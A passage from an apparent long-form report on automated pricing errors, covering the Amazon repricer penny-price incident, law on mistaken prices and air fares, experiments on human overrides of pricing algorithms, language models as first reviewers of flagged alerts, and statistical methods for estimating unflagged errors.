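Sellers who shipped their own orders were in a much better position than those who used Fulfilment by Amazon. They could cancel orders before packing them, and one seller wrote on ChannelX that their packing team checks the price of every order. Amazon's warehouses did not check prices. The seller on ChannelX had noticed a wrongly priced order by luck and quickly set the stock of the affected items to zero.

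Cancelled orders also hurt sellers. Customers who had expected a bargain left bad reviews, and some sellers lost the position now known as the Featured Offer. Amazon promised not to penalise sellers for the error and charged no fees for cancelled orders. It told sellers to ask the software company about compensation for orders that had already shipped.

Press reports give different explanations for the failure. Fortune describes a self-reinforcing loop in which the software kept cutting prices until they reached a penny. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* points out that the software should never have gone below the seller's minimum price, and concludes that it somehow failed to apply this limit. That weekend, RepricerExpress's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, said only that a problem had "caused incorrect pricing to be sent to Amazon" and that the company was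 still investigating.

A loop alone doesn't explain the failure very well. Bringing a £50 item down to 1p takes 81 cuts of 10%, or one every 44 seconds for an hour. Whatever started the fall, the price floors that some sellers had set should have stopped it, so those floors must have failed too.

Amazon had its own alerts for suspicious prices, which sellers could opt out of, though Doherty advised customers to leave them on. A week earlier, Amazon had announced that from 14 January 2015 sellers could no longer opt out of all the rules and would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product. It is unclear from the reports how many of the sellers had turned the alerts off, or whether Amazon flagged any of the 1p prices. An alert might not have helped Go2Games, whose staff were at a party. To prevent these sales, Amazon would have had to block the prices before they went live.

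### Undoing a sale

Sellers could cancel many of the 1p orders because an online order is often not yet a contract. Richard Lloyd, then head of the British consumer organisation Which?, told Channel 4 News that under some companies' terms, there is no contract until the company dispatches or even delivers the goods. He also said retailers don't usually have to honour a price that is clearly a mistake.

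English courts have long refused to enforce a contract if the buyer must have known that the seller was mistaken about its terms. In a 1939 case, a merchant offered Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when he meant a price per skin. A pound contained about three skins, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. The judge decided the buyer, who knew the trade, must have realised the offer was a mistake.

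Courts have applied the same principle to online shops. In 2003, an employee in Singapore accidentally listed a laser printer worth S$3,854 for S$66. Six buyers ordered 1,606 printers, some in the middle of the night. The courts found that the buyers knew about the error, so the seller did not have to deliver.

Courts in the United States can be more generous to sellers. In 2001, California's Supreme Court released a car dealer from the sale of a used Jaguar that a newspaper had advertised for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The buyer had no reason to suspect a mistake, but the court ruled for the dealer because the mistake was made in good faith and enforcing the sale would have been unfair.

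Deciding what the buyer knew is harder when the buyer is software. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2020, after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange caused trades at about 250 times the market rate and the exchange reversed them. The court considered what the programmer of the winning side's software had known and intended, and found that he hadn't been trying to exploit a mistake. The exchange had therefore broken its contract by reversing the trades. A court might be less sympathetic to a programmer who writes a bot specifically to find pricing errors.

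The law best protects sellers against the pricing errors that are easiest to detect. A buyer who pays 1p for a games console can hardly claim to have thought the price was right, but one who pays $16.04 for a cartridge after a month of small cuts can reasonably assume it is on sale, and nobody could recognise a 50-cent error. Sellers are therefore least likely to reverse the slow and small errors that tests tend to miss.

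Even a strong legal case may not be worth pursuing. The 220 orders that Go2Games lost contained about £50 of goods each, which is too little to justify suing each customer. The company appealed to its customers instead, and some returned their items. Another seller threatened customers with debt collectors in an email that a reader posted on ChannelX. According to The Conversation, some online retailers cancel the orders and send an apology with a small gift.

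### Mistaken air fares

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on post-purchase price increase* (2011) forbids airlines to raise the price of a ticket after the customer has paid in full, unless a government tax or fee has increased. The Department of Transportation explained in 2012 that the rule also applied to mistaken fares, and that airlines couldn't avoid it by reserving the right to cancel those fares. For the next few years, the department generally made airlines honour mistaken fares.

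The department became concerned that some customers were buying mistaken fares in bad faith. News of a cheap fare spreads so quickly online that an airline may sell thousands of tickets before it can correct the price. In February 2015, United's Danish website offered very cheap fares because of a currency error, but only to customers who gave Denmark as their billing country. Thousands of people asked the department to make United honour the tickets. The department refused because United hadn't marketed the fares to customers in the United States, and it noted that some buyers had given a false billing country.

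Three months later, the U.S. Department of Transportation changed its approach. Its *Enforcement Policy Regarding Mistaken Fares* allows an airline to cancel a mistaken fare if the airline proves that the fare was a mistake, refunds the ticket and repays reasonable expenses the customer incurred because of the purchase, such as non-refundable hotel bookings and visa fees. The airline can ask for receipts.

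This can make cancelling much cheaper than honouring. Suppose an airline sells 1,000 business-class tickets for $550 instead of $8,200, and the buyers have spent an average of $300 on other bookings. Cancelling the tickets costs $300,000 on top of the refunds. If half the seats would otherwise have sold at the full fare, honouring the tickets costs about $3.55 million. If the seats would have stayed empty, honouring the tickets costs very little and may even earn the airline more than cancelling.

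Some airlines honour mistaken fares to maintain goodwill. Cathay Pacific did so after selling business-class tickets from Vietnam to North America for as little as $675, according to Fortune's *Cathay Pacific Honors $16,000 First-Class Fares Sold for $675* (2019). United once honoured fares accidentally filed at $0, according to AVweb's *United Gives It Away (By Mistake)*.

The U.S. Department of Transportation intended its 2015 policy on mistaken fares to last only until it issued a final rule on them, but the policy was still on its list of current guidance more than ten years later. The department's *Enhancing Flexibility of Air Fare Price Advertising* (July 2026) proposed withdrawing nine guidance documents on fare advertising, but not the mistaken-fare policy. The ban on raising a fare after purchase also remains in force, so an airline that cancels a mistaken fare is relying on the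 department's decision not to enforce the ban.

Malaysia's aviation regulator, CAAM, gives the example in *Post-purchase price increase* of a passenger who pays RM800 for a business-class ticket that should have cost RM12,000. It says the airline can't charge him the difference.

### Price failures in 2025 and 2026

The travel-deal company Going had found 15 mistaken air fares in 2025 when it spoke to Moneywise (2025), more than twice as many as in 2024 and more than in any earlier year. Its spokesperson suggested that airlines' growing use of AI and automated pricing was one reason for the increase.

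Going's own list shows another cause more clearly, which is new partnerships between airlines. These accounted for about half of the 16 mistake fares it had counted by the time of its newsletter *Record-breaking mistake fares in 2025* (2025). In one case, an airline priced a return trip at the one-way fare, while its partner charged the normal price. This resembles the cartridge pack error, because the one-way fare was probably correct for a one-way trip. If the mistake halves the price, it also passes a test that flags only fares below a third of the previous one.

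The count is a poor measure of how often airlines make pricing mistakes. It includes only fares low enough to interest Going's customers, so it leaves out small errors and fares that were too high. Going also thought some of the 16 might have been deliberate discounts. An increase from about seven to 16 could mean airlines made more errors or Going found more of them.

Cruise lines make pricing errors too. Holland America cancelled a customer's fully paid booking and asked for $1,530 more, according to the consumer advocate Elliott (*Holland America canceled my cruise because of a pricing error*, October 2026). The US ban on raising prices after purchase covers a cruise only if the package includes a scheduled flight.

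Going's published explanations and the description of the cruise case don't show whether the companies' own tests had flagged the prices. A mistaken fare that stays on sale for three hours may have passed every test, or it may have been flagged and waiting for review. Customers would see the same cheap ticket either way, but the airline would need a better test in the first case and faster reviews or an automatic hold in the second.

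## Whether reviewers improve the flagged cases

A flag achieves nothing until someone acts on it, and a reviewer can make a price worse as well as better. The case for exception review rests on three premises:

1. The tests pick out cases in which people know something the system doesn't, or can find it out.
2. Reviewers have the time and attention to do so.
3. The price they choose is better than the system's.

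A review improves a case only if all three conditions are true of that case. If each were true of 80% of flagged cases, independently of the others, reviews would improve only about 51% of flagged cases.

### What people know

Reviewers can sometimes decide a case from the product description alone. In the public purchasing records that Babarytskyi and colleagues studied, some butter was listed at 83.6 hryvnia a kilogram, when the typical price was 400. Annotators confirmed this as an error because 83.6 was the price of a 200-gram pack. They cleared whole-grain pasta that cost more than twice the typical price because it was a more expensive variety.

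The first premise is questionable because a test measures how unusual a price is, which may have little to do with how much anyone knows about it. Hotel managers' overrides were more useful for group bookings, for example, but the price for such a night can look normal, in which case a price test would not flag it. A reviewer may also know nothing about a flagged product beyond what is on the screen, and Walmart's staff rejected many alerts that the designers counted as real errors.

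### Zalando's managers and its algorithm

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether people improve automated prices. It reports two experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer that employed three of the four researchers.

Each week, Zalando's algorithm forecasts demand for every product in each country at 15 possible discounts. It then chooses the discounts that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Limits stop it from changing a price too suddenly. Category managers, each responsible for a narrow range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then override the algorithm with a deeper discount, which applies in every country. A second group of managers approves these overrides in batches of up to thousands of products and checks only the overall level of discounts. Overrides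 made up about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

The category managers chose the products themselves, without flags. The experiments therefore test whether people set better prices than the system, but not whether a flagging rule would have sent them to the right products.

In the first experiment, Zalando limited its risk by using only the half of the overrides that its software expected to do worst, ranked by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. For 15 days, Zalando blocked the overrides for randomly chosen groups of products and let the rest through. The experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries, and the category managers didn't know about it.

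The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time Zalando blocked all overrides in the treated groups, including those its software expected to do well. The table shows the effect of blocking on products that had overrides:

| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit | 95% range for profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First experiment: worst half | −65% | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
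| Second experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Second experiment: worse half | −27% | −21% | +11% | −9% to +30% |
| Second experiment: better half | −50% | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

Across Zalando's whole range, including products without overrides, blocking had no clear effect on profit. The managers' good and bad decisions roughly cancelled out. This fits the small contribution that Zeni attributed to US Airways' analysts.

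The last row is the best evidence for the third premise. If blocking the better overrides cut profit by 32%, those overrides had raised profit about 47% above what the algorithm's prices would have earned.

The 237% in the first row makes the gain look larger than it was. The third row concerns the same kind of override, but that experiment found a much smaller gain, which could have been zero. The first percentage is probably so high partly because profit in that experiment was close to zero to begin with, and even a rise from €1 to €3.37 is 237%. When Huelden and colleagues divided the products in the first experiment into two groups by predicted quality, one group would have made a loss without the blocking and the other a profit.

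The experiments were also short for a fashion business. Managers often cut prices because they think Zalando has too much stock, and a coat that doesn't sell this month may need a deeper discount at the end of winter. A 15-day experiment would miss that cost.

Bad overrides probably came partly from managers setting the same discount in every country. Suppose the algorithm sets a discount of 10% in Germany and 30% in Poland, and the manager sets both to 30%. Customers in Germany then get an extra 20 percentage points off that they might not have needed. When Zalando blocked the overrides, prices for the same product varied more between countries.

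Huelden and colleagues think good overrides worked because managers could set prices outside the algorithm's limits. Zalando's software had predicted which overrides would do relatively well, so some of the benefit may have come from prices that its forecasts already supported but its limits ruled out, rather than from managers' knowledge. Zalando might get some of the same benefit by loosening the limits.

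Zalando could also use the prediction as an exception test on managers' overrides, letting most through and holding those its software expects to lose money. The existing approval step could not do this because nobody involved in it looked at individual prices.

### Dividing quotes between salespeople and a model

In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer studied an American metals retailer whose salespeople set a price for each customer's order. They built a separate model of each salesperson from that person's past quotes. Each model applies the salesperson's habits more consistently than the salesperson does, for example by ignoring whether the previous day went well. It does not search for the most profitable price.

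In an eight-day experiment with 17 salespeople, each salesperson first entered a price. For about 60% of quotes, chosen at random, they then received an email recommending their model's price, and for the rest, a similar email without a recommendation. The 2,075 quotes contained 4,142 separately priced lines. Profit averaged $105.11 a line with a recommendation and $94.16 without, mainly because customers accepted more of the quotes that had a recommendation.

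Part of this gain may have been luck. Salespeople moved the price towards the model's on 19.5% of lines with a recommendation and 14.1% of lines without one, so the emails changed few prices. A recommendation can't affect the customer if the price stays the same, yet customers accepted 51.9% of the lines that salespeople left unchanged after seeing a recommendation, against 45.4% of the unchanged lines in the other group. Salespeople may have left different kinds of line alone in the two groups, but this could explain only part of the gap. Even if customers would have rejected all the extra lines that salespeople changed after seeing a recommendation, removing comparable lines from the other group would have raised its 45.4% only to about 48%.

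Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer also simulated a division of labour. They estimated how likely customers were to accept different prices, then calculated the expected profit on 11,621 past quotes:

| Who sets the price | Expected profit | Gain over salespeople |
|---|---:|---:|
| Salespeople | $2,417,149 | |
| Their models | $2,536,058 | 4.9% |
| Models for 68% of quotes, salespeople for 32% | $2,606,208 | 7.8% |

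In the last row, another model assigned each quote to either the salesperson or the pricing model, whichever it predicted would earn more. Salespeople did better on very large or small orders, unusually cheap or expensive metal, and orders with many items. This setup is closer to exception review than the experiment was, because software chose which cases went to people.

Salespeople added about $70,000 to what the models' prices alone would have earned, or $19 for each of the roughly 3,770 quotes they priced. At $36 an hour, their work pays for itself if a quote takes less than about half an hour. The estimate depends on how customers would have responded to prices they were never offered, so it is weaker evidence than Zalando's experiments.

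A simpler rule did almost as well, increasing expected profit by 6.7%. It kept the salesperson's price when that price differed greatly from the model's and used the model's price otherwise. A large difference may mean the salesperson has learned something on the phone, such as that the customer needs the metal urgently, while a small one is more likely to be noise. But this rule saves no staff time, because a person has to price every quote first.

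### When software chose the cases

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, by Kesavan and Kushwaha, studies a car parts retailer whose software flagged products for removal from particular stores. Merchants could overrule the software and keep the products. For about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software's decisions in roughly 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

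The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining ones. This makes sense because past sales are a poor guide to a new product's future sales, and a merchant may know that more cars will soon need the part. For a mature product, the software has plenty of data and the merchant may have little to add.

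The pattern may carry over to pricing, although the 5.77% doesn't, because the merchants were deciding whether to stock a product. It suggests that a pricing team should give people more say over new products, where several of the usual tests can't be run, than over products with a long history.

An override can also affect later prices by producing new data. If software has only ever charged $40 for a cartridge, it has no sales data at $44 until a manager tries that price. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises a theoretical study of this effect by Maxime Cohen and co-authors. The study finds that people and an algorithm together can outperform either alone, but only if the people's judgement is different enough to give the algorithm new information without being too biased. Early overrides help mainly by improving what the algorithm learns, and later ones by correcting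 its errors. Marriott warns that frequent overrides damage forecasts, but this study suggests a few early ones might improve them.

### Time to look

The second premise, that reviewers improve the flagged cases, often fails because checking and changing prices takes time and effort. An average product category at Zalando contains about 39,000 products, which would take 325 hours to review at 30 seconds each, so managers can review only a few. The hotel managers that Garcia and colleagues studied set worse prices because changing them took effort.

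People who choose their own cases may also start late or pick the wrong ones. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that let local managers change prices. The managers began only after two months and tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. Flags could help by directing attention to other products.

### Attention when most flags are false

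A reviewer can also look straight at an error and miss it. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

On a pricing desk, the comparable figure is the test's precision. Errors may be only 0.1% of all prices, but a reviewer with a good test sees them much more often than that. The table applies Wolfe's results to three of the thresholds from the earlier bell-curve example, using the nearest miss rate for each:

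| Right prices flagged | Errors in the queue | Precision | Missed by reviewers | Errors noticed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 698 | 41% | 7% | 649 |
| 1% | 900 | 8% | 16% | 756 |
| 5% | 975 | 2% | 30% | 683 |

Lowering the threshold from the second row to the third sends reviewers 75 more errors, but they notice 73 fewer. A firm could therefore set its threshold too low even if reviews cost nothing.

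Miss rates on a pricing desk probably differ from those in experiments where people search a picture for a few seconds. A price reviewer has minutes to read the figures, and the alert may already mark the cost as suspect. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that most misses of rare targets disappeared when people could correct the answer they had just given, which suggests that the misses came largely from answering too quickly. But even with more time, a reviewer who has just cleared 50 correct prices in a row probably feels a similar temptation to answer quickly.

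Research on automation monitoring is more relevant to the prices that nobody flags than to the flagged ones. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. The problem didn't appear when watching the system was their only task. A hotel manager who leaves ordinary Tuesdays to the software while doing other work is in a similar position to the people with several tasks, unlike a reviewer working through a queue of alerts, who already knows where to look.

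### Language models as first reviewers

A firm could have a language model check every flag first and send only the doubtful cases to people. The model can read a product description, look up a supplier's record and write down reasons for its decision, and it doesn't become less careful after 50 false alarms. The most useful recent tests of this approach come from computer security, where analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and few are attacks.

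*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 100 security alerts, half of them real. GPT-5 classified 98% of the alerts correctly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly classified every real alert and 92% of the false ones. If a model did as well as Claude on the earlier list of 10,890 price flags, it would keep all 900 real errors and only about 800 false alarms, raising precision from 8% to 53%.

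A more realistic test produced much worse results. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave models 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks, and made the models decide which records to search. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the work, and the models missed at least 40% of the attack alerts with every one and 70% with the worst.

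The models often took an empty search as a reason to dismiss an alert. When their searches found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. A model reviewing prices could similarly find no competitor's price for a new cartridge wrongly listed at $80 and conclude that nothing was wrong.

Asking a model to check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. In one design, the check corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

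Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among four agents, all using the same language model:

1. The first decides what evidence is needed and later proposes a decision.
2. The second runs the searches and records the results.
3. The third looks for reasons why the proposed decision is wrong, without seeing the reasoning behind it.
4. The fourth weighs both sides, and needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It can also ask for more searches.

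This design missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people. It did almost as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that a firm can run itself, so how the work was organised seems to have mattered more than the model's size.

However, the test was easier than these figures suggest. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Forwarding only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attacks, or 2.2%, slightly better than the four agents did. The agents didn't know this in advance, but the result is only weak evidence that they would recognise an error that looks ordinary.

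### Shared blind spots

The main objection to a model reviewer is that it may make the same mistakes as the pricing system. *LLP* (2025) describes a language model that prices goods for individual online sellers. About 40% of the model's failures came from sellers' personal preferences, such as wanting a quick sale. Missing product details, poor comparable products, and faulty reasoning each caused 20%.

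A second model given the same description and comparable products might catch faulty reasoning, but it would have little chance of catching errors caused by missing details or poor comparisons. If it caught 90% of the reasoning errors and none of the others, it would find only 30% of the failures, leaving aside those that involve sellers' preferences.

This problem can exist even when a model agrees with human auditors. The auditors in *A Modular LLM Framework for Explainable Price Outlier Detection* judged each price alongside comparable products and their median prices, and the researchers assumed this information was credible. If the comparisons were wrong, the auditors and the model could agree on the wrong answer. The system also did badly on 12 hard-to-price products, such as very large packs and portable homes, flagging nine when only three were overpriced. Unusual products like these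 are the most likely to reach a reviewer.

People can share a system's blind spots, especially if they see its decision before giving their own. Babarytskyi and colleagues had annotators label prices both with and without the system's decision in view.

None of these studies measured how often a pricing system and a model reviewer make the same mistake. A separate reviewer can correct some reasoning errors even when it uses the same language model. In the four-agent design, the fourth agent corrected 31 wrong proposals without making any correct ones wrong. But it could also order new searches, which matters more when the data are wrong. If a supplier's file gives $56 as the cost of one cartridge, a reviewer, human or model, who has only that file will find a price of $80 reasonable. To find the error, the reviewer needs the invoice, the manufacturer's pack size or some other source that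 the pricing system didn't use.

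## Estimating the errors that no one flagged

Reviewers' verdicts show a test's precision but not its recall, because the errors it missed are among the prices nobody checked. For this reason, Ramakrishnan and colleagues had no recall figure for Walmart's live system.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no analysis of the flagged cases alone can solve the problem. Their argument applies to the earlier example, in which reviewers found 600 errors among 800 flagged prices. Two catalogues could both produce those results, one with all 999,200 unflagged prices right and the other with all of them wrong. The reviewers' records would be identical, so any calculation from them would give the same answer for both catalogues. To avoid understating the misses in the second, it would have to allow for 999,200 misses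 in the first, where there are none.

High precision can even discourage people from looking further. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives the example of a language model that labels job advertisements as remote. A researcher who checked a sample of the advertisements labeled remote would have found almost all the labels correct and stopped there, without learning how many remote jobs the model had missed.

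A low error rate among unflagged prices doesn't prove that a test is good either. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the rate:

error rate among unflagged prices = b × (1 − R) / (1 − f)

Here b is the share of all prices that are wrong, R is recall and f is the share flagged. Suppose 0.1% of a retailer's toy prices are wrong and its test catches 90% of them, so about 0.01% of the unflagged toy prices are wrong. If 0.01% of its book prices are wrong and the test catches 20% of them, about 0.008% of the unflagged book prices are wrong. The book department looks slightly better by this measure, although its test misses four errors out of five.

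### Training on the test's own flags

A firm that trains its detector on reviewers' verdicts can make a blind spot permanent. If the detector never flags a certain kind of error, reviewers never confirm one, and the next version has no examples to learn from.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated this problem for an insurer in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. Two characteristics of a claim made fraud more likely, and both mattered equally, but the insurer's model initially gave the first twice as much weight. In each of 50 runs, the insurer investigated 1,000 claims, always choosing the one with the highest predicted probability of fraud. Every claim it chose had the highest possible value of both characteristics. The investigations therefore revealed the combined effect but not how much each characteristic contributed, and the model settled on the wrong weights.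 When the insurer instead chose claims at random, giving those more likely to be fraudulent a greater chance of selection, the model learned the right weights.

A price detector could get stuck in the same way if it flagged only products whose price looked odd compared with both the cost and competitors' prices. It would have trouble learning about the cartridge pack error, which looked odd only compared with competitors' prices.

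One remedy is to spend part of the review capacity on other cases. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes several ways to choose them, including at random or by how unsure the model is. Random selection is a slow way to learn about rare errors. If a team that reviews 960 cases a day spent a tenth of its time on random unflagged prices, and 0.04% of those were wrong, it would find an error about every 26 days. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) reports that in one test on credit card data, the model learned the most when only the most suspicious cases were investigated. Reviewing random cases therefore won't always produce a better detector, although the risk of a permanent blind spot is real.

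### Auditing a random sample

A random sample of unflagged prices is more useful for measuring what the tests miss. Suppose a retailer draws 3,000 unflagged prices at random, checks each one carefully and finds no errors. If 0.1% of the unflagged prices were wrong, the chance of drawing 3,000 correct ones would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 errors in a million unflagged prices.

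If a sample of n prices contains no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. This limit rises quickly if the sample contains errors. The last column of the table assumes that reviewers have confirmed 600 errors among the flagged prices.

| Errors found in 3,000 | Simple estimate per million | Upper limit per million (95%) | Lowest plausible recall |
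|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 38% |
| 1 | 333 | 1,580 | 28% |
| 2 | 667 | 2,100 | 22% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,580 | 19% |

In the earlier example, the tests missed 400 errors and recall was 60%. A sample of 3,000 from that catalogue would contain no errors about 30% of the time, so a clean audit is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

At $3 a check, the audit costs $9,000. Lowering the limit to 100 errors per million would take 30,000 checks and cost $90,000. A cleverer way of choosing which prices to check can't reduce the cost by much unless the retailer already knows something about where the errors are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that to rule out 1,000 or more errors in a million, any audit that always passes an error-free catalogue needs at least 950 checks on average, even if it chooses each item after seeing the previous results. The simple random sample needs about 3,000.

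An audit needs far fewer checks when relevant items are common. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's own example, software picks out 30,000 of 100,000 sentences as possibly relevant to a topic. If a check of 300 of the other 70,000 finds nothing relevant, the software could still have missed up to 853 relevant sentences. But it has found at least 4,983 relevant ones, so its recall is at least 85%. A price test that had caught only 600 errors would need a much larger audit to show the same recall.

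Scaling up from a sample is unreliable when errors are rare. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, tried it on a list of restaurants with 106 duplicates among 367,653 possible pairs. A random 2% sample contains about two duplicates on average, and each one adds 50 to the estimate. The estimates from four such samples differed widely.

The auditors will also miss some errors. If they notice only 70% of the wrong prices they see, the retailer has to divide the upper limit by 0.7, which raises it from 1,000 to about 1,430. The 70% figure may be optimistic, because people in Wolfe's experiment missed more targets when targets were rarer, and perhaps no more than one in a thousand of these prices is wrong.

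If staff use the results of an audit sample to improve a test, they need a new sample to measure the improved version. They will have changed the test to catch the errors they found, so it would do better on the old sample than on the rest of the catalogue.

### Planting errors

A retailer can also plant errors in a copy of its catalogue and count how many the tests flag. If they flag 80 of 100 misplaced decimal points, their recall for that kind of error is about 80%. The retailer knows where the errors are, so nobody has to check thousands of correct prices to find them. The retailer can also add a few planted errors to the review queue to measure how many the reviewers notice.

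The result can depend on where the retailer plants the error. If it imitates the pack error by changing the cartridge's price from $40 to $80 and leaving the cost at $28, a test for unusual markups will flag the cartridge. The original error passed that test because the cost was wrong too. The retailer should plant the incorrect $56 cost in the supplier's file and let the software calculate the price.

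Planted errors, like the simulated bookings used to test the airline methods, measure recall only for the kinds of error someone imagined. A British seller testing a repricer in advance would probably have tried misplaced decimal points, but not a false £4.49 delivery charge in Amazon's data. Reusing real errors helps a little, but a firm can reuse only those that someone has already found. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two experiments in which researchers put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four software documents, which professionals then inspected.

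### Comparing two detectors

A firm can estimate how many errors two detectors both missed by comparing the errors each one found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one detector finds 60 errors, another finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The first detector found 30 of the second one's 50 errors, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all errors, its own 60 must come from a total of 100:

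total errors = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the detectors found 80 different errors (60 + 50 − 30), so they missed an estimated 20. A version by the statistician Chapman, which corrects for small samples, gives a total of 99 errors. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

The firm has to record which errors each detector found, because the totals of 60 and 50 don't reveal the overlap. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers a method for inspectors who kept no such record, but the method needs data from several inspected items.

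The estimate assumes that one detector is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it. Two price tests rarely meet this condition, because they tend to use the same data. Suppose there are another 100 errors that neither detector can find because both rely on the same wrong costs. The counts would still be 60, 50 and 30, and the estimate would still be 20 missed errors, but the true number would be 120. Chung and colleagues likewise limit their estimates to errors that someone would eventually detect.

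The estimate can also be too high. If one detector mostly catches low prices and the other mostly catches high ones, they may share only five errors, which would give an estimated total of 600. False alarms also raise the estimate because they increase each detector's count without increasing the overlap. If ten of the first detector's 60 errors and ten of the second's 50 were false alarms, the correct calculation would be 50 × 40 / 30, or about 67 errors in total, and the detectors would have missed about seven instead of 20. Reviewers therefore need to confirm the errors before counting them.

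A random sample can serve as the second detector, since it doesn't favour errors that are easy to find. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), which is about counting cases of disease, cites work that combines capture-recapture with random sampling. The rarity of pricing errors is again a problem. A random sample of 3,000 prices from a catalogue in which 0.1% are wrong would contain about three errors, too few for a useful overlap with the first detector's.

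### A worked example from Ukraine

In November 2026, Babarytskyi and colleagues used a random audit and planted errors to evaluate their system for checking public purchases. They had 16,103 food items from Prozorro, Ukraine's public procurement site. The first version of the system could compare 15,450 of them with similar items, and it flagged 627.

The study used a sample of 400 prices that contained far more flagged ones than a simple random sample would. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then judged, without seeing the system's decision, whether an auditor should examine each price.

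| Group | Items | Sampled | Confirmed | Each sampled item represents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged, highest risk | 50 | 50 | 21 | 1 item |
| Flagged, other | 577 | 100 | 32 | about 6 items |
| Not flagged | 14,823 | 250 | 1 | about 60 items |

After weighting, the first version's precision was 34% and its recall was 78%. Calculating recall requires the unflagged items, but the estimate depends heavily on the only one that Claude confirmed as an error. That item represents 60 others and accounts for 22% of the estimated total. If the sample had left it out, estimated recall would have been 100%. One confirmed error among the 247 unflagged items that Claude could judge is also compatible with about 280 misses, which would put recall at 43%.

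The labels were a larger source of uncertainty. The first author, who is not a professional auditor, checked 80 of the items without seeing Claude's labels. They agreed on 82% of the 78 items that both could judge. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the author confirmed an item that Claude had rejected, and in the other two the reverse happened. Most of the 12 were poor comparisons, such as vanilla sugar shown beside the price of ordinary sugar. Claude allowed for the difference, but the author took the reference price literally.

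Six of those 12 were among the 36 unflagged items the author checked. If the same proportion held for all 14,823 unflagged items, the system would have missed about 2,500 and its recall would be below 10%. This estimate is probably much too pessimistic, given the vanilla sugar, but professional auditors would have to judge the items to confirm this.

Babarytskyi and colleagues planted errors in 3% of the items, divided equally among four kinds of error. They repeated this three times and averaged the results. The table shows the share of planted errors each method caught among the food items.

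| Method | Moderate (such as double or half) | Strong (5 or 10 times too high or low) | Wrong unit (1,000 times too high or low) | Total price entered as unit price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three standard deviations | 1% | 18% | 92% | 70% |
| Improved screening tests | 49% | 79% | 90% | 91% |
| Screening plus a model trained on the labels | 33% | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| The same, but always flagging extreme prices | 38% | 74% | 89% | 89% |

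The improved screening tests caught an average of 77% of planted errors across the four kinds. If nine out of ten real errors were moderate and the rest were split evenly among the other three kinds, the tests would catch about 53%. A single recall figure from planted errors therefore depends on how many of each kind the firm plants.

The trained model raised precision on the labelled items from 48% to 64%, but it missed about a quarter of the wrong-unit errors. Babarytskyi and colleagues decided to give auditors two separate signals, one for prices the model considers risky and one for any extreme price. They also warn that the labels and the system may miss the same errors, because Claude models helped to design and program the system and to label the data.

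### Labels made with the system's decision in view

A language model had already labelled the same 400 items in September, when each item came with the system's decision and risk score and the riskiest items came first. Claude labelled them again without the decision and confirmed 42% of the flagged items in the highest-risk group, down from 52%, and 32% in the other flagged group, down from 37%.

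Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure or judgement one has already seen, would produce this shift, since here it would mean agreeing with the system's flags. Babarytskyi and colleagues call the shift consistent with anchoring but don't attribute it to anchoring alone, because the second round also had different reference prices, a different layout and a shuffled order, and nobody had recorded which version of the model did the first round. The first round also confirmed more of the unflagged items, four against one in the second. Anchoring should have led it to confirm fewer, so the first round may have had a lower threshold for confirming any item.

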